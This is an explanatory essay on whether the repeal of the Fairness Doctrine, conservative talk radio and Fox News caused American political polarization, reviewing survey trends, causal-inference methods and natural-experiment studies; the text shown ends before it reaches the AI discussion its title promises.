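# Did media deregulation, cable news or social media polarize the public? What the evidence implies for forecasting AI's social effects

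## What polarization is, and what it takes to show that a medium caused it

Political polarization is the division of a population into opposed political camps. Americans have grown much colder towards the party they oppose since the late 1970s, and many people blame the media. One common story begins on August 4, 1987, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, repealed the Fairness Doctrine. This rule, in place since 1949, required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national the next year, partisan cable channels and social media followed, and, in this story, the country divided. Dennis Patrick, who chaired the FCC at the time, told Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, that the division was there all along and that repeal "just allowed us to see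 how divided we are."

The order of events fits both accounts. Choosing between them requires defining "divided" carefully, because the word covers several things that can change independently.

### Four meanings of the word

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards other parties. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* points out that two people can agree almost entirely on taxes or immigration and still think each other untrustworthy. Ideological polarization is how far apart people's positions on policy are. Affective and ideological polarization can move in opposite directions, according to a research review by Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (2019). Elite polarization is the distance between the positions of politicians or parties, as opposed to voters.

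In partisan sorting, party membership comes to line up with ideology or social identity. This is easy to mistake for ideological polarization. The political scientist Fiorina distinguishes the two in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an imaginary electorate of 300 people. The last column of the table adds a simple measure of the distance between the parties, which is the Republican average minus the Democratic average when each liberal scores −1, each moderate 0 and each conservative +1.

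| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 0.8 |
| Pure sorting | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 2.0 |
| Pure polarization | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 0.8 |

Between the first row and the second, 30 conservative Democrats and 30 liberal Republicans swap parties. The gap between the parties more than doubles, although nobody changes an opinion. In the third row, no moderates remain, but the gap is unchanged. A widening gap between Democrats and Republicans is therefore weak evidence that Americans' views have become more extreme.

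Researchers still dispute which of these happened in the United States. Fiorina (2024), in *Once More Unto the Breach*, argues that the public has sorted but not polarized. The shares of Americans who call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative have barely changed in fifty years, while the share of Democrats who call themselves liberal has more than doubled. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, reach a different answer. They used an algorithm to split respondents to a long-running national survey into two clusters based on their answers to 14 policy questions, ignoring party labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the clusters' average positions rose 64%, from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, and nearly all of the increase came between 2008 and 2020.

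These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fiorina argues that opinions have become more consistent across issues without becoming more extreme, and greater consistency alone can increase the distance between the clusters. Suppose four people answer two yes-or-no questions, and every combination of answers occurs once. The best split into two clusters separates them completely on one question and not at all on the other, for an average distance of 0.5. If instead two people answer yes to both and two answer no to both, each question still divides the group evenly, but the average distance is 1. Young similarly says in the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* that people with left-wing views on one issue now less often hold right-wing views on another.

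Consistency is probably only part of the explanation, though. Young and colleagues also found that the left-leaning cluster moved left over the period while the right-leaning one hardly moved, which is a change in what people think. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of opinion research, cites work by Ojer and colleagues in which the ideological gap between the parties widened while each party became more mixed, especially the Democrats after 2010. Simple sorting would make them less mixed.

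The distinction matters for media explanations because different kinds of polarization need different causes. A radio host who teaches conservative Democrats that they belong with the Republicans causes sorting without changing anyone's mind about policy. This sorting could still raise hostility. Iyengar and colleagues cite findings that people whose party and ideology line up became more hostile to the other side without necessarily changing their positions.

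### The trend to explain

Most of the evidence on affective polarization comes from one survey question, the feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, asks people to rate the parties and other groups from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. A person's score is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party.

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro) reports an average score of 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. The rise of 28.9 points is slightly more than one standard deviation of the 1978 scores, so the average partisan of 2020 would have been unusually hostile in 1978. The average rose by about 2.8 points per decade before 2000 and 9.3 points per decade afterwards.

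The University of Arizona's figures, from the same survey, show that warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 in 1978 to 20.6 in 2024, while warmth towards one's own party barely changed, from 70.7 to 70.1. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the share of partisans who rated the other party 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

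Some of the measured rise comes from a change in the survey. The ANES added online interviews to its in-person ones in 2012, and the pandemic ruled out in-person interviews in 2020. Where both methods were in use, Tyler and Iyengar found gaps about 8 to 9 points wider online. They estimate that the rise from 1980 to 2020 is 27.1 points as surveyed but 18.9 with the method held constant. They can't tell which method is more accurate, since people may soften their views for an interviewer or exaggerate them online. Warmth toward the other party also declined within live interviews. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) gives average ratings of 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. So the trend is real, but a media explanation may have to account for a rise nearer 20 points than 29.

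It is less clear that the thermometer measures hatred. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, objects that respondents may be cheering for their own party, or thinking of politicians and television hosts when they rate a party. They may also just disagree with its policies. Fiorina cites a survey in the northeastern states in which 17% of Yankee fans would mind a child marrying a Red Sox fan, while 19% of Republicans would mind a child marrying a Democrat and 32% of Democrats would mind a child marrying a Republican. A low rating shows that respondents dislike something about the other party, but researchers need other evidence to establish what they dislike.

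### The four links of a media explanation

To explain this trend by a change in the media, one has to establish four things:

1. The change altered what broadcasters, channels or platforms offered.
2. People were exposed to the new material in significant numbers.
3. Exposure altered their attitudes.
4. The effect was large enough, and came at the right time, to account for the national trend.

People often treat evidence for one link as evidence for the whole chain. The claim that repealing the Fairness Doctrine cleared the way for Fox News fails at the first link. As the fact-checking site Snopes notes, the doctrine applied only to holders of broadcast licences, so it very likely would never have constrained a cable channel. Talk radio is a better case, because the doctrine did cover radio stations.

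Even a large change in the supply of news is weak evidence that what people watch or read has changed. Iyengar and colleagues describe conflicting studies of how much people seek out news that suits their politics, and some find that Americans mostly choose ideologically neutral sources. Watching partisan news is also weak evidence of being influenced by it, because the most polarized people are the keenest to watch. A partisan channel would therefore have a polarized audience even if its programs had no effect.

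Popular accounts tend to skip the fourth link, which is mostly arithmetic. If a channel widens its viewers' thermometer gap by 5 points, a substantial effect, and a fifth of partisans watch it, the national average rises by 1 point, or about 3% of the 28.9. The timing must also fit. Young and colleagues found that issue polarization plateaued from 1988 to 2008, so anyone who blames a cause that grew steadily through those years would have to explain why it had so little effect on people's policy views for so long.

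### How researchers isolate a cause

The effect of a supposed cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both. If a woman watches a partisan channel for ten years and rates the other party at 20, no record exists of the rating she would have given had she not watched it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies to countries as well as people. Poynter's account of the Fairness Doctrine's repeal says no one can be sure what would have happened had the doctrine survived.

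Researchers can get around the problem for groups, though not for individuals, usually by running a randomized experiment. Holland (1985) observes in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that correlation does not establish causation, but that conclusions from a carefully designed experiment are often valid. Tyler and Iyengar ran a randomized experiment to test whether the ANES inflates hostility by asking dozens of political questions before the thermometer questions. Of 1,000 people, a random half answered about 40 political questions, and the other half answered questions about phones, leisure and food. Everyone then rated the parties. Because chance decided who got which survey, the two groups were alike on average, so each group's ratings could be used to estimate how the other would have responded after the other survey. The political questions lowered the gap by an estimated 2.7 points,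 with a standard error of 3.0, which is indistinguishable from no effect and rules out a large increase.

Media experiments are messier because people don't always do what researchers ask. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 randomly chosen people to watch a partisan channel for a month, and only 400 do. Comparing those 400 with a control group would bring back the old problem, since people who watched probably differ from those who didn't. It is safer to compare all 1,000 with the control group. This gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not people complied. If that effect is 2 points, nobody in the control group watched, and the request did nothing to those who ignored it, then the effect on the people who did watch is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and reports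 of experiments sometimes confuse them.

Researchers can't repeal a broadcasting rule for a random half of the population, so they look for a natural experiment, in which chance or an unrelated decision exposes some people to a cause and not others. They often use an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts exposure to the cause and affects the outcome only through that exposure. One study that Iyengar and colleagues discuss used state right-of-way laws, which affect how easily companies can lay cables, as an instrument for internet access.

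The calculation is the same division as before. If friendlier laws raised the share of people with internet access by 10 percentage points and the thermometer gap by 0.3 points (both numbers are invented), access would widen the gap by 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3 points. This estimate covers only people whose access depended on the laws. It fails if the laws are connected to partisan feeling other than through internet access, for instance because the states that passed them were already polarizing faster. Researchers can look for signs of such a connection but can't prove that none exists, so readers have to judge how plausible each instrument is.

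### From one person to a whole society

An experiment can perfectly measure a technology's effect on individuals and still miss most of its effect on society. The society-wide effect is what happens when everyone has the technology, including how politicians, media and friends respond.

Suppose that without the imaginary channel, which a fifth of partisans watch, every partisan in the country would have a thermometer gap of 30 points. Once it is on the air, politicians attack each other more harshly to get airtime, rival stations copy its style, and viewers argue with their relatives. The gap rises to 40 points among partisans who never watch and 45 among viewers. An experiment that pays some viewers to switch off might find an effect of 5 points, which averages to 1 point across all partisans because only a fifth of them watch. The channel's full effect is 11 points, since the national average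 rose from 30 to 41. The experiment misses the other 10 because viewers who switch off still live in the country the channel changed.

An experiment can also overstate a channel's effect on the country. If viewers would have heard the same message on talk radio without the channel, the channel made no difference to the country, even though an experiment comparing it with no partisan news at all would find an effect. So the arithmetic for the fourth link is only a first estimate, and a small experimental effect does not settle the question for either side. Detecting the missing 10 points requires comparing whole societies, or regions large enough to have their own politicians and media. There are few such cases, and many other things change in each of them at the same time. Boxell and colleagues had twelve countries, and they warn that twelve is too few for firm conclusions about causes.

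## The repeal of the Fairness Doctrine and the rise of conservative talk radio

If deregulation polarized the public, it most likely did so through radio, because political talk boomed there within a few years of the Fairness Doctrine's repeal. Whether repeal caused the boom depends partly on what the rule had required of stations and how strictly the FCC enforced it.

### What the rule required

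The FCC adopted the doctrine in 1949 to loosen an older policy that forbade stations to editorialize. According to *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine* (Pickard, 2018), most progressives of the 1940s wanted to keep that ban because they expected station owners to fill the air with the views of big business, and they saw the new rule as a consolation prize.

The doctrine required stations to give reasonable coverage to controversial issues and to contrasting views on them. A station did not have to balance any single program or give each side equal time, which is a separate rule for political candidates. *From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025), a working paper on talk radio, quotes the writer David Foster Wallace as saying that, in practice, a station with a three-hour show by a host on one side had to run another long show from the other side. Rush Limbaugh's program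 would have been legal under the doctrine, but a station that bought it would have had to fill a second block of airtime with something that might attract far fewer listeners.

In the 1960s the FCC added two narrower rules. Under the personal attack rule, as Snopes describes it, a station that broadcast an attack on someone involved in a public issue had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape, and offer airtime to reply. The political editorial rule gave a similar right to the opponents of any candidate the station endorsed. Both rules remained after the doctrine was repealed, until a federal appeals court ordered the FCC to drop them in 2000, so Limbaugh became famous while the people he attacked still had a formal right of reply.

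The legal basis for the Fairness Doctrine was the argument that radio frequencies are scarce, so the government may attach conditions to their use. That argument does not extend to newspapers or cable channels, which need no public frequencies.

### Many complaints, few penalties

Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, describe two stages of enforcement after a complaint. In the first, the FCC asked the station to respond. The station paid legal fees and spent staff time doing so, and could be ordered to give the complainant free airtime. In the second, if the station would not cooperate, the FCC could revoke or refuse to renew its licence.

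The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969, by 8 votes to 0, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. The case began in November 1964, when station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute program by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis spent about two minutes attacking the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station's owner offered to sell it to him at the rate Hargis paid, $7.50 for 15 minutes. The FCC sided with Cook. The Court did too, ruling that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters. The justices added that they would reconsider if experience showed that such rules reduced coverage of controversial issues.

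Critics of the Fairness Doctrine argue that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. The FCC largely let stations decide how much controversy to cover, but every controversial program exposed them to demands for free airtime, so the cheapest course was to broadcast as little controversy as the FCC would tolerate.

Politicians learned early to use the doctrine against hostile broadcasters. It later emerged that Cook's complaint was part of a campaign by the Democratic National Committee, which had ordered 50,000 copies of his book in advance, heard the Hargis broadcast through its own monitoring, and helped him file. By the 1964 election, the Democrats' campaign had sent stations 1,035 letters and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until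 they found it too expensive to continue. Most stations that carried Hargis dropped him. Nixon's aides later used the threat of complaints against the television networks, and interest groups used it too. When the beverage industry bought advertisements against a California recycling measure, its supporters wired 500 stations to demand free time from any that ran them, and two-thirds of the stations refused the advertisements.

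Defenders of the doctrine answer that the FCC hardly ever punished anyone. Pickard reports that only one broadcaster, the conservative preacher Carl McIntire, seems to have lost a licence directly because of it, in 1973. Many conservatives also thought the rule helped them, which would be hard to explain if it had plainly silenced the right. Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, told the FCC that without the rule her side could not have got even the "measly five percent" of coverage it had. Newt Gingrich voted to write the doctrine into law.

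The number of lost licences reveals little about whether the doctrine discouraged political shows, because a station that avoided politics was never punished. Punishment would be rare under either a weak rule or a very effective one. The recycling episode is better evidence because stations turned something away, but it is a single episode, and much of the other testimony came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule gone. The doctrine probably discouraged one-sided political shows, particularly on small stations that could not afford lawyers, and had the most effect when somebody organized the complaints.

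### The road to repeal

Deregulation began before Ronald Reagan's appointees controlled the FCC. In early 1981 the commission dropped guidelines that called for AM stations to give 8% of their airtime, and FM stations 6%, to news, talk and public affairs. It kept the Fairness Doctrine, but in 1985 it concluded in a report that the doctrine no longer served the public interest. The commissioners argued that listeners now had many outlets, and that the prospect of having to give free reply time deterred stations from covering controversial issues.

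Congress tried to save the rule by writing it into law. The bill passed the Senate by 59 votes to 31 and the House by 302 to 102, but Reagan vetoed it in June 1987, calling such regulation "antagonistic to the freedom of expression". The Senate majority was one vote short of the two-thirds of those voting needed to override a veto. On August 4, the FCC voted unanimously to repeal the doctrine.

### What stations did next

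The number of talk stations in Pienkny's data had been flat for years before repeal, then rose from 127 to 633 in the ten years after it.

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, tracked the formats that stations across the radio dial reported to an industry yearbook. They found a clear break around 1987, when informational formats (news, talk and public affairs) began to increase their share. On AM, these made up 4.3% of formats in 1975, about 6.7% in 1987 and 27.6% in 1995, according to the figures in their 1998 article. The 1981 deregulation had no such effect, which suggests that something about 1987 mattered beyond a general relaxation of the rules. But an informational format need not be political, let alone conservative.

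The doctrine covered both AM and FM, but the informational share on FM rose only from 4.6% in 1975 to 7.4% in 1995. If repeal alone had led stations to air political talk that the doctrine had suppressed, that talk should have appeared on both bands.

AM stations probably turned to talk because they had lost their music audience to FM, which sounds better, and because speech loses little sound quality on AM. FM overtook AM in total listening in 1979, and music fell from 91% of AM formats in 1975 to 52% in 1995. At the same time, satellites made national shows affordable. Networks had previously sent programs to stations over rented telephone lines, one at a time and at high fees. Satellites let them send several at once for much less, and a small station that could not have paid for its own host, producer and call screeners could buy a show made elsewhere.

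But neither development explains why talk radio grew when it did. FM had overtaken AM eight years before the repeal, and the first satellite network for continuous radio programming started in 1981, yet talk radio did not grow until after the repeal.

Limbaugh's influence is harder to separate from that of repeal. His show went national on August 1, 1988, three days short of a year after the FCC's vote. It started on 56 stations, had nearly 300 stations and about 5 million weekly listeners by 1990, and reached 610 stations and over 17 million listeners by 1993. Other hosts then followed a proven commercial model. Limbaugh's talent as an entertainer could explain most of the boom, but he himself credited repeal, and Lars Larson, another conservative host, told Poynter that modern talk radio would not have emerged without it. Limbaugh had hosted a local talk show since 1984, while the doctrine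 was still in force. Repeal plausibly made it easier to sell such a show to hundreds of stations, since none of them now had to buy a liberal counterpart.

Repeal freed both sides equally, so it does not explain why conservatives came to dominate talk radio. On the Media's *How Conservative Talk Radio Came to Dominate the Airwaves* counts 17 conservatives among the 20 most popular talk hosts. In the same program, the historian Brian Rosenwald says radio executives prefer one-sided stations because they think mixed viewpoints would confuse listeners, much as Beethoven would on a country station. That would explain why a station with one conservative hit added more conservatives, but not why the first big hit was conservative.

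Repeal probably did affect programming, but AM stations were also looking for a new product and had a cheap way to deliver one. Without those conditions, repeal might have changed very little.

### How many people listened

Pienkny finds that the talk audience grew by only 38% between 1987 and 1998 while the number of talk stations rose fivefold, so the average station had roughly 70% fewer listeners than before. *Political Talk Radio and Rural Conservatism* (Xiong, 2024) finds faster growth, from about 6% of the radio audience before repeal to 15% by the mid-1990s, but it uses trade-magazine ratings that combine talk with news. In a 1993 poll that Hazlett and Sosa cite, one adult in six regularly listened to call-in shows about politics and current events.

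In the ANES surveys before 1987, people who heard campaign news on the radio were no more Republican than anyone else, but in later surveys they were. Radio could have turned listeners into Republicans, or Republicans could have started listening because they found something they liked.

### Did talk radio change votes?

To tell these apart, Pienkny needed a factor that made talk radio grow faster in some places but was unrelated to their politics. Pienkny proposes the amount of talk radio a place already had. In places with little talk radio in 1980, new shows faced few established hosts, and satellites had made it cheap to enter the market.

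The data cover 152 radio markets, which contain 576 counties and about two-thirds of the US population. The instrumental variable is each market's talk share in 1980, the percentage of radio listening that went to talk stations. The first step uses it to predict how much the talk share grew by 1995. Each extra point of talk share in 1980 predicts 0.53 points less growth. The second step tests whether counties with higher predicted growth moved towards the Republicans after 1987, compared with other counties in the same state.

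Presidential voting trends in counties with high and low predicted growth did not diverge before repeal. A gap had opened by 1992 and lasted for decades. The table shows how much further the top quarter of counties by predicted growth moved towards the Republicans than the bottom quarter, in percentage points of the two-party vote.

| Election | Few controls | Adding population density, rural share and college education | Full controls |
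|---|---|---|---|
| President | 5.8 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Senate | 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| House | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The full controls add income, exposure to Chinese imports and to the NAFTA trade agreement, and local cancer rates, which predict where drug companies marketed opioids. The estimates stay positive but are imprecise. Pienkny recalculated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the markets and found that the presidential effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7.5 points. The House estimates are even less precise. Only the 2002 election shows a statistically significant effect on its own, although the House elections combined also show one.

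Pienkny also repeated the analysis, replacing talk with three other formats, including easy listening and hit music. The predicted growth of these formats had no visible relation to votes. This counts against the idea that any change in local radio formats would produce the same pattern.

However, the design cannot isolate the effect of repeal, because repeal reached every market on the same day and left none for comparison. Satellites and Limbaugh's show also reached the whole country, and they too had the most room to expand where talk radio was scarce. The results would look the same if cheap syndication alone had caused the boom. A comparison between counties also cannot detect a change that all of them shared, so the study does not show that Republicans gained nationally, and the party lost the presidential elections of 1992 and 1996 while talk radio was booming.

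A more technical problem comes from regressing growth on its own starting level. Growth is the 1995 share minus the 1980 share, so the 1980 share appears on both sides of the equation, and it follows that:

slope of growth on 1980 share = (slope of 1995 share on 1980 share) − 1

The left side is negative whenever differences between markets shrink, for any reason, and survey error alone can make them appear to shrink. If the 1980 survey happened to miss some talk listeners in Bakersfield, talk radio there would seem to grow by 1995 even if nothing had changed. Pienkny addresses this by using talk shares from 1977, which do not contain the 1980 survey's errors. The slope is then −0.43, and the voting results are much the same. That makes survey error an unlikely explanation, but markets may have been converging for other reasons, so the strong negative slope is not itself evidence that repeal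 had any effect.

The equation also implies that the counties the study treats as most exposed to conservative talk radio still had less talk radio in 1995 than the least exposed ones. A slope of −0.53 means that 47% of any difference between markets in 1980 remained in 1995. The top and bottom quarters of counties differ by about 6 points in predicted growth, which corresponds to a gap in talk share of about 11 points in 1980 and about 5 points in 1995. Treating the counties with less talk radio as more exposed makes sense if only the new talk was political, and Pienkny cites Rosenwald's finding that most earlier hosts kept their politics to themselves. But stations in established talk markets could also replace those hosts with conservatives, and the format data do not show which ones did.

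The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If a sixth of adults listened regularly when talk and news had about 15% of the audience, then 6 more points of talk share would add roughly another 7% of adults as regular listeners. More than half of these new listeners would have had to switch to voting Republican to raise the party's vote by 4.1 points on their own. Even a rise of 1.5 points, the bottom of the range, would require about a fifth of them to switch. This is rough arithmetic, and occasional listeners, conversations and changes in the candidates could all add to the effect. Counties with little talk radio in 1980 may also have drifted right partly for reasons unrelated to radio.

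Another of Pienkny's results strengthens that suspicion. Using the same method, Pienkny estimates that talk radio added 2.8 deaths per 100,000 people from alcohol, drugs and suicide, a rise of about 12%. Hosts may have turned listeners against doctors and psychiatric care, but these deaths also follow economic decline, which affects votes too. The estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance once the analysis controls for income.

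Xiong avoids the problem of the starting level by comparing counties on their number of FM stations in 1987 and the length of their residents' commutes. People listen to the radio in their cars, and they are more likely to hear political talk if little else is on. Surveys from 1994 and 1996 confirm that people who drove a lot in counties with few FM stations were especially likely to listen to political talk. After 1988, Republicans gained in counties with few stations and long commutes, relative to other counties. Where commutes were short, the number of stations made no difference.

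Long commutes and few stations are typical of rural areas, which had other reasons to turn Republican. The result survives when Xiong controls for rural population, income and education, lets their effects change after 1988, and separately accounts for manufacturing jobs and union membership. Xiong also looks at counties inside the National Radio Quiet Zone, an area around the Virginia–West Virginia border where the government restricts transmitters to protect scientific and military receivers. Long commutes there were not associated with Republican gains, as expected if radio was responsible, but so few counties lie wholly inside the zone that this is weak evidence. The two studies have different weaknesses and reach similar conclusions, so talk radio probably helped Republicans, though how much is very uncertain.

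### A shift to the right is not polarization

If every voter in a county moves slightly towards the Republicans, the county becomes more Republican without becoming more divided. Votes also don't directly measure hostility, and neither study measures how warmly people felt towards the other party.

Pienkny's best evidence of polarization concerns politicians. Who donates to a candidate gives a rough measure of the candidate's ideology. By this measure, Republican candidates for the House in 1986 were about equally conservative in areas with high and low predicted growth in talk radio. By 1996 they were more conservative in the areas with high predicted growth, while Democratic candidates showed no clear difference between the two.

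The evidence on voters is less clear. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) studied Limbaugh's influence on the 2016 and 2020 elections, using accidental overlaps between radio frequencies that left his show with less competition for listeners in some counties. Donald Trump did better where exposure to the show was higher. Yet they conclude that the show did not necessarily change people's policy preferences, but fitted their existing beliefs into a coherent conservative story. That is closer to sorting than to opinions becoming more extreme. Republicans in the more exposed counties expressed more conservative views, while an earlier version of the study reported more moderate views among Democrats there. If so, both groups were further right than in less exposed counties, and the gap between them was not necessarily wider.

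The national timing doesn't fit well either. Talk radio grew fastest between 1988 and the mid-1990s, well before most of the rise in issue polarization or the thermometer gap. Effects might take years to build up, but that explanation needs separate evidence of a delay.

The size of the audience also limits how much of the trend listening could have caused directly. The average gap was about 27 points in 1978, and the largest possible gap is 100. If a sixth of partisans listened regularly and talk radio drove all of them to the maximum, the national average would have risen by about 12 points, well short of the 19 that Tyler and Iyengar estimate after correcting for changes in the survey. Any realistic effect on listeners would be much smaller. Talk radio could account for most of the trend only by changing people who did not listen, for instance by influencing which candidates they had to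 choose between.

### Conservative radio under the doctrine

There was a great deal of partisan radio before 1987, while the doctrine was still in force, which suggests that the rule did not keep it off the air. Writing for the Cato Institute, the historian Paul Matzko reports that McIntire's show was on more than 400 stations by 1964, with an estimated 20 million listeners, about as many as Limbaugh had a generation later.

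Matzko later joined Oliver Engist and Erik Merkus to test whether McIntire, Hargis and a third host, Clarence Manion, had changed how people voted between 1950 and 1970. They compared counties before and after local stations picked up the shows. ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024) reports that the broadcasts swayed listeners towards the Republicans. The counties showed little sign of a shift before the shows arrived, which supports the view that the broadcasts caused it, although Pienkny describes the effects as small.

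The Fairness Doctrine did not prevent a national network of conservative radio hosts from forming, so repeal was not strictly necessary for one. But the network's heyday ended after the Kennedy administration and its allies used the rules against it, so the doctrine could restrain broadcasters when someone chose to use it. If the doctrine had survived into the 1990s, its effect on Limbaugh would have depended on how many people complained and how seriously the FCC took the complaints.

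The earlier boom in fiercely partisan radio reached an audience of comparable size in the early 1960s, yet in 1978 the thermometer gap was still less than half its 2020 level. The programs did differ in airtime. Hargis's attack on Cook came in a 15-minute slot, while Limbaugh was on for three hours a day.

### Calls to bring the doctrine back

Supporters of the doctrine soon tried to revive it. A 1991 bill failed under the threat of another veto, and they tried again after Bill Clinton's election in 1992. By then conservative hosts had an audience to mobilize against the effort. The FCC deleted the unused rule from its books in 2011, but people still discuss it. Pickard notes that after the 2016 election some analysts blamed the news coverage partly on the loss of protections like the doctrine, and that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still wanted a way to revive it. Lazaryan (2024), in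 *Don't blame Ronald Reagan for Fox News*, examined an Instagram post that traced America's polarization to Reagan's veto.

A revived doctrine would have to cover the media people now use. Lazaryan cites a 2011 analysis by the Congressional Research Service, which thought the government probably could not constitutionally apply the doctrine to cable or satellite services. If the doctrine applied only to radio, it would cover a small part of what partisans watch, hear and read.

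Stations could also respond by dropping politics, which is cheaper than adding the opposing views that supporters expect. Under the original rule, informational formats never filled more than a small part of the AM dial. Some people might welcome less political talk, but it would not produce the balanced debate that the doctrine promised.

The least tested assumption is that hearing both sides would make people less hostile. The radio studies estimate the effect of adding more conservative talk radio in a place. None of them compares listeners who heard only Limbaugh with listeners who heard Limbaugh followed by a liberal host, so they don't estimate how enforced balance would affect feelings between the parties.

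A new fairness doctrine would give the FCC, whose members the president appoints, the power to decide what counts as a controversial issue and a fair reply. Aides to both Kennedy and Nixon saw how useful that power could be against critics.

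## Fox News and the growth of partisan cable television

Fox News began broadcasting on October 7, 1996, a few months after MSNBC and sixteen years after CNN. As a cable channel, it never came under the Fairness Doctrine. Fox fits the timing of polarization better than talk radio does, because it reached most cable subscribers by about 2002 and the thermometer gap grew more than three times as fast after 2000 as before.

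The channels became more partisan. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) identified two-word phrases that separated conservative from liberal members of Congress, such as "death tax", a Republican phrase in 2000, and counted them in the channels' transcripts. Fox was consistently more conservative than CNN and MSNBC. MSNBC resembled CNN until about 2006, when its managers adopted a more liberal strategy. The effect on viewers is harder to establish.

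### Why comparing viewers with non-viewers fails

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) reports survey data from 2000 in which 37.5% of people who said they had watched Fox in the past week were Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Fox may have converted some of its viewers, or Republicans may have been more inclined to watch. CNN's audience was also more Republican than the rest of the sample, so some of the difference is probably because Republicans were more drawn to cable news in general.

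Following the same people over time would only partly solve this. Someone who starts watching Fox in 2004 and votes Republican in 2008 may have been drifting right already, which could be why they started watching. People also misreport what they watch. In a smaller sample from the same survey, 16.6% recalled watching Fox in the past week, but only 3.5% had recorded a full half hour of it in a viewing diary.

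Local cable companies chose whether to carry Fox News and which channel number to give it, and researchers used both choices as natural experiments.

### The arrival of Fox, town by town

Cable systems in the 1990s could carry only a limited number of channels, and Fox News had to negotiate with each cable company. AT&T Broadband had bought a company that signed up early, and by November 2000 it offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia signed late and offered it in 7.5% of its towns. Neighbouring towns could therefore differ in whether they had Fox News for reasons that had little to do with their residents.

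DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns in 28 states, a fifth of which had Fox News by the 2000 election. They estimated that Fox raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 percentage points when they compared towns within the same congressional district, and by 0.7 points when they compared towns within the same county. Both estimates adjust for differences between the towns, since those with Fox were larger and more urban, and their cable systems had 45 channels on average instead of 25. Without these adjustments, the Republican share rose less between 1996 and 2000 in towns with Fox (5.9 points) than in towns without it (7.1 points).

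Two checks support the result. In 1996, the towns that got Fox had voted much like other towns in the same district or county. They also showed no unusual shift in voting between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996, when the channel could not have affected them.

However, an earlier draft of the study found no effect. That draft weighted all towns equally, included several hundred towns with doubtful data, and covered only 24 states. The later choices are reasonable, and weighting by votes gives a better picture of the average voter, but a result that depends on such choices deserves less confidence. Martin and Yurukoglu later found that nearly 40% of the places the study classified as lacking Fox actually had it. Such errors usually make an effect harder to detect, so they probably don't explain why the study found one.

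DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox shifted about 200,000 votes nationally in 2000. Their method implies a shift of about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, giving him the presidency. The estimate of how persuasive Fox was depends on who counts as a viewer. Fox convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if the audience is everyone who recalled watching, and 11% to 28% if it is the much smaller group in the diaries. Some of the gain came from turnout, especially in Democratic districts, where Fox seems to have mobilized conservatives who might have stayed home.

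This natural experiment had a short life. Once nearly every cable system carried Fox, there were no towns left to compare.

### What a channel number can reveal

Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association, in *The partisan news effect on politics* (2017), that the idea for a second method came from a merger dispute. While Comcast was buying NBC Universal, Bloomberg complained that its business news channel might be put at position 400, where nobody would find it. If Bloomberg's worry was justified, channel numbers affect viewing.

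People who finish a program often flick through nearby channels, and for historical reasons the most popular ones have low numbers. A viewer is therefore more likely to come across Fox News at channel 25 than at channel 65. Its number depended largely on when the local cable system had upgraded its equipment and which channels the system was negotiating with at the time. Cable companies then mostly kept the numbers the same to avoid confusing their customers.

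Martin and Yurukoglu used Fox's channel number as an instrumental variable. Improving its position by one standard deviation, or roughly 14 places in the line-up, increased average viewing of Fox by about 2.5 minutes a week. It also raised the Republican vote in 2008 by about 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched because of the better position.

The method fails if cable companies gave Fox better positions where people already liked it. Martin and Yurukoglu looked for signs of this in several ways:

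- Satellite subscribers see a national line-up, so the local cable number should not affect them. It did not predict how much Fox they watched, although it did for cable subscribers in the same zip codes.
- Fox's position was not related to how areas had voted or donated in 1996, before the channel could have influenced anyone.
- Areas whose age, income and other characteristics predicted a large Fox audience had, if anything, slightly worse positions for it.

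The satellite check is the most convincing of these because it compares neighbours who differ mainly in the equipment they use.

### From 2.5 minutes to an hour

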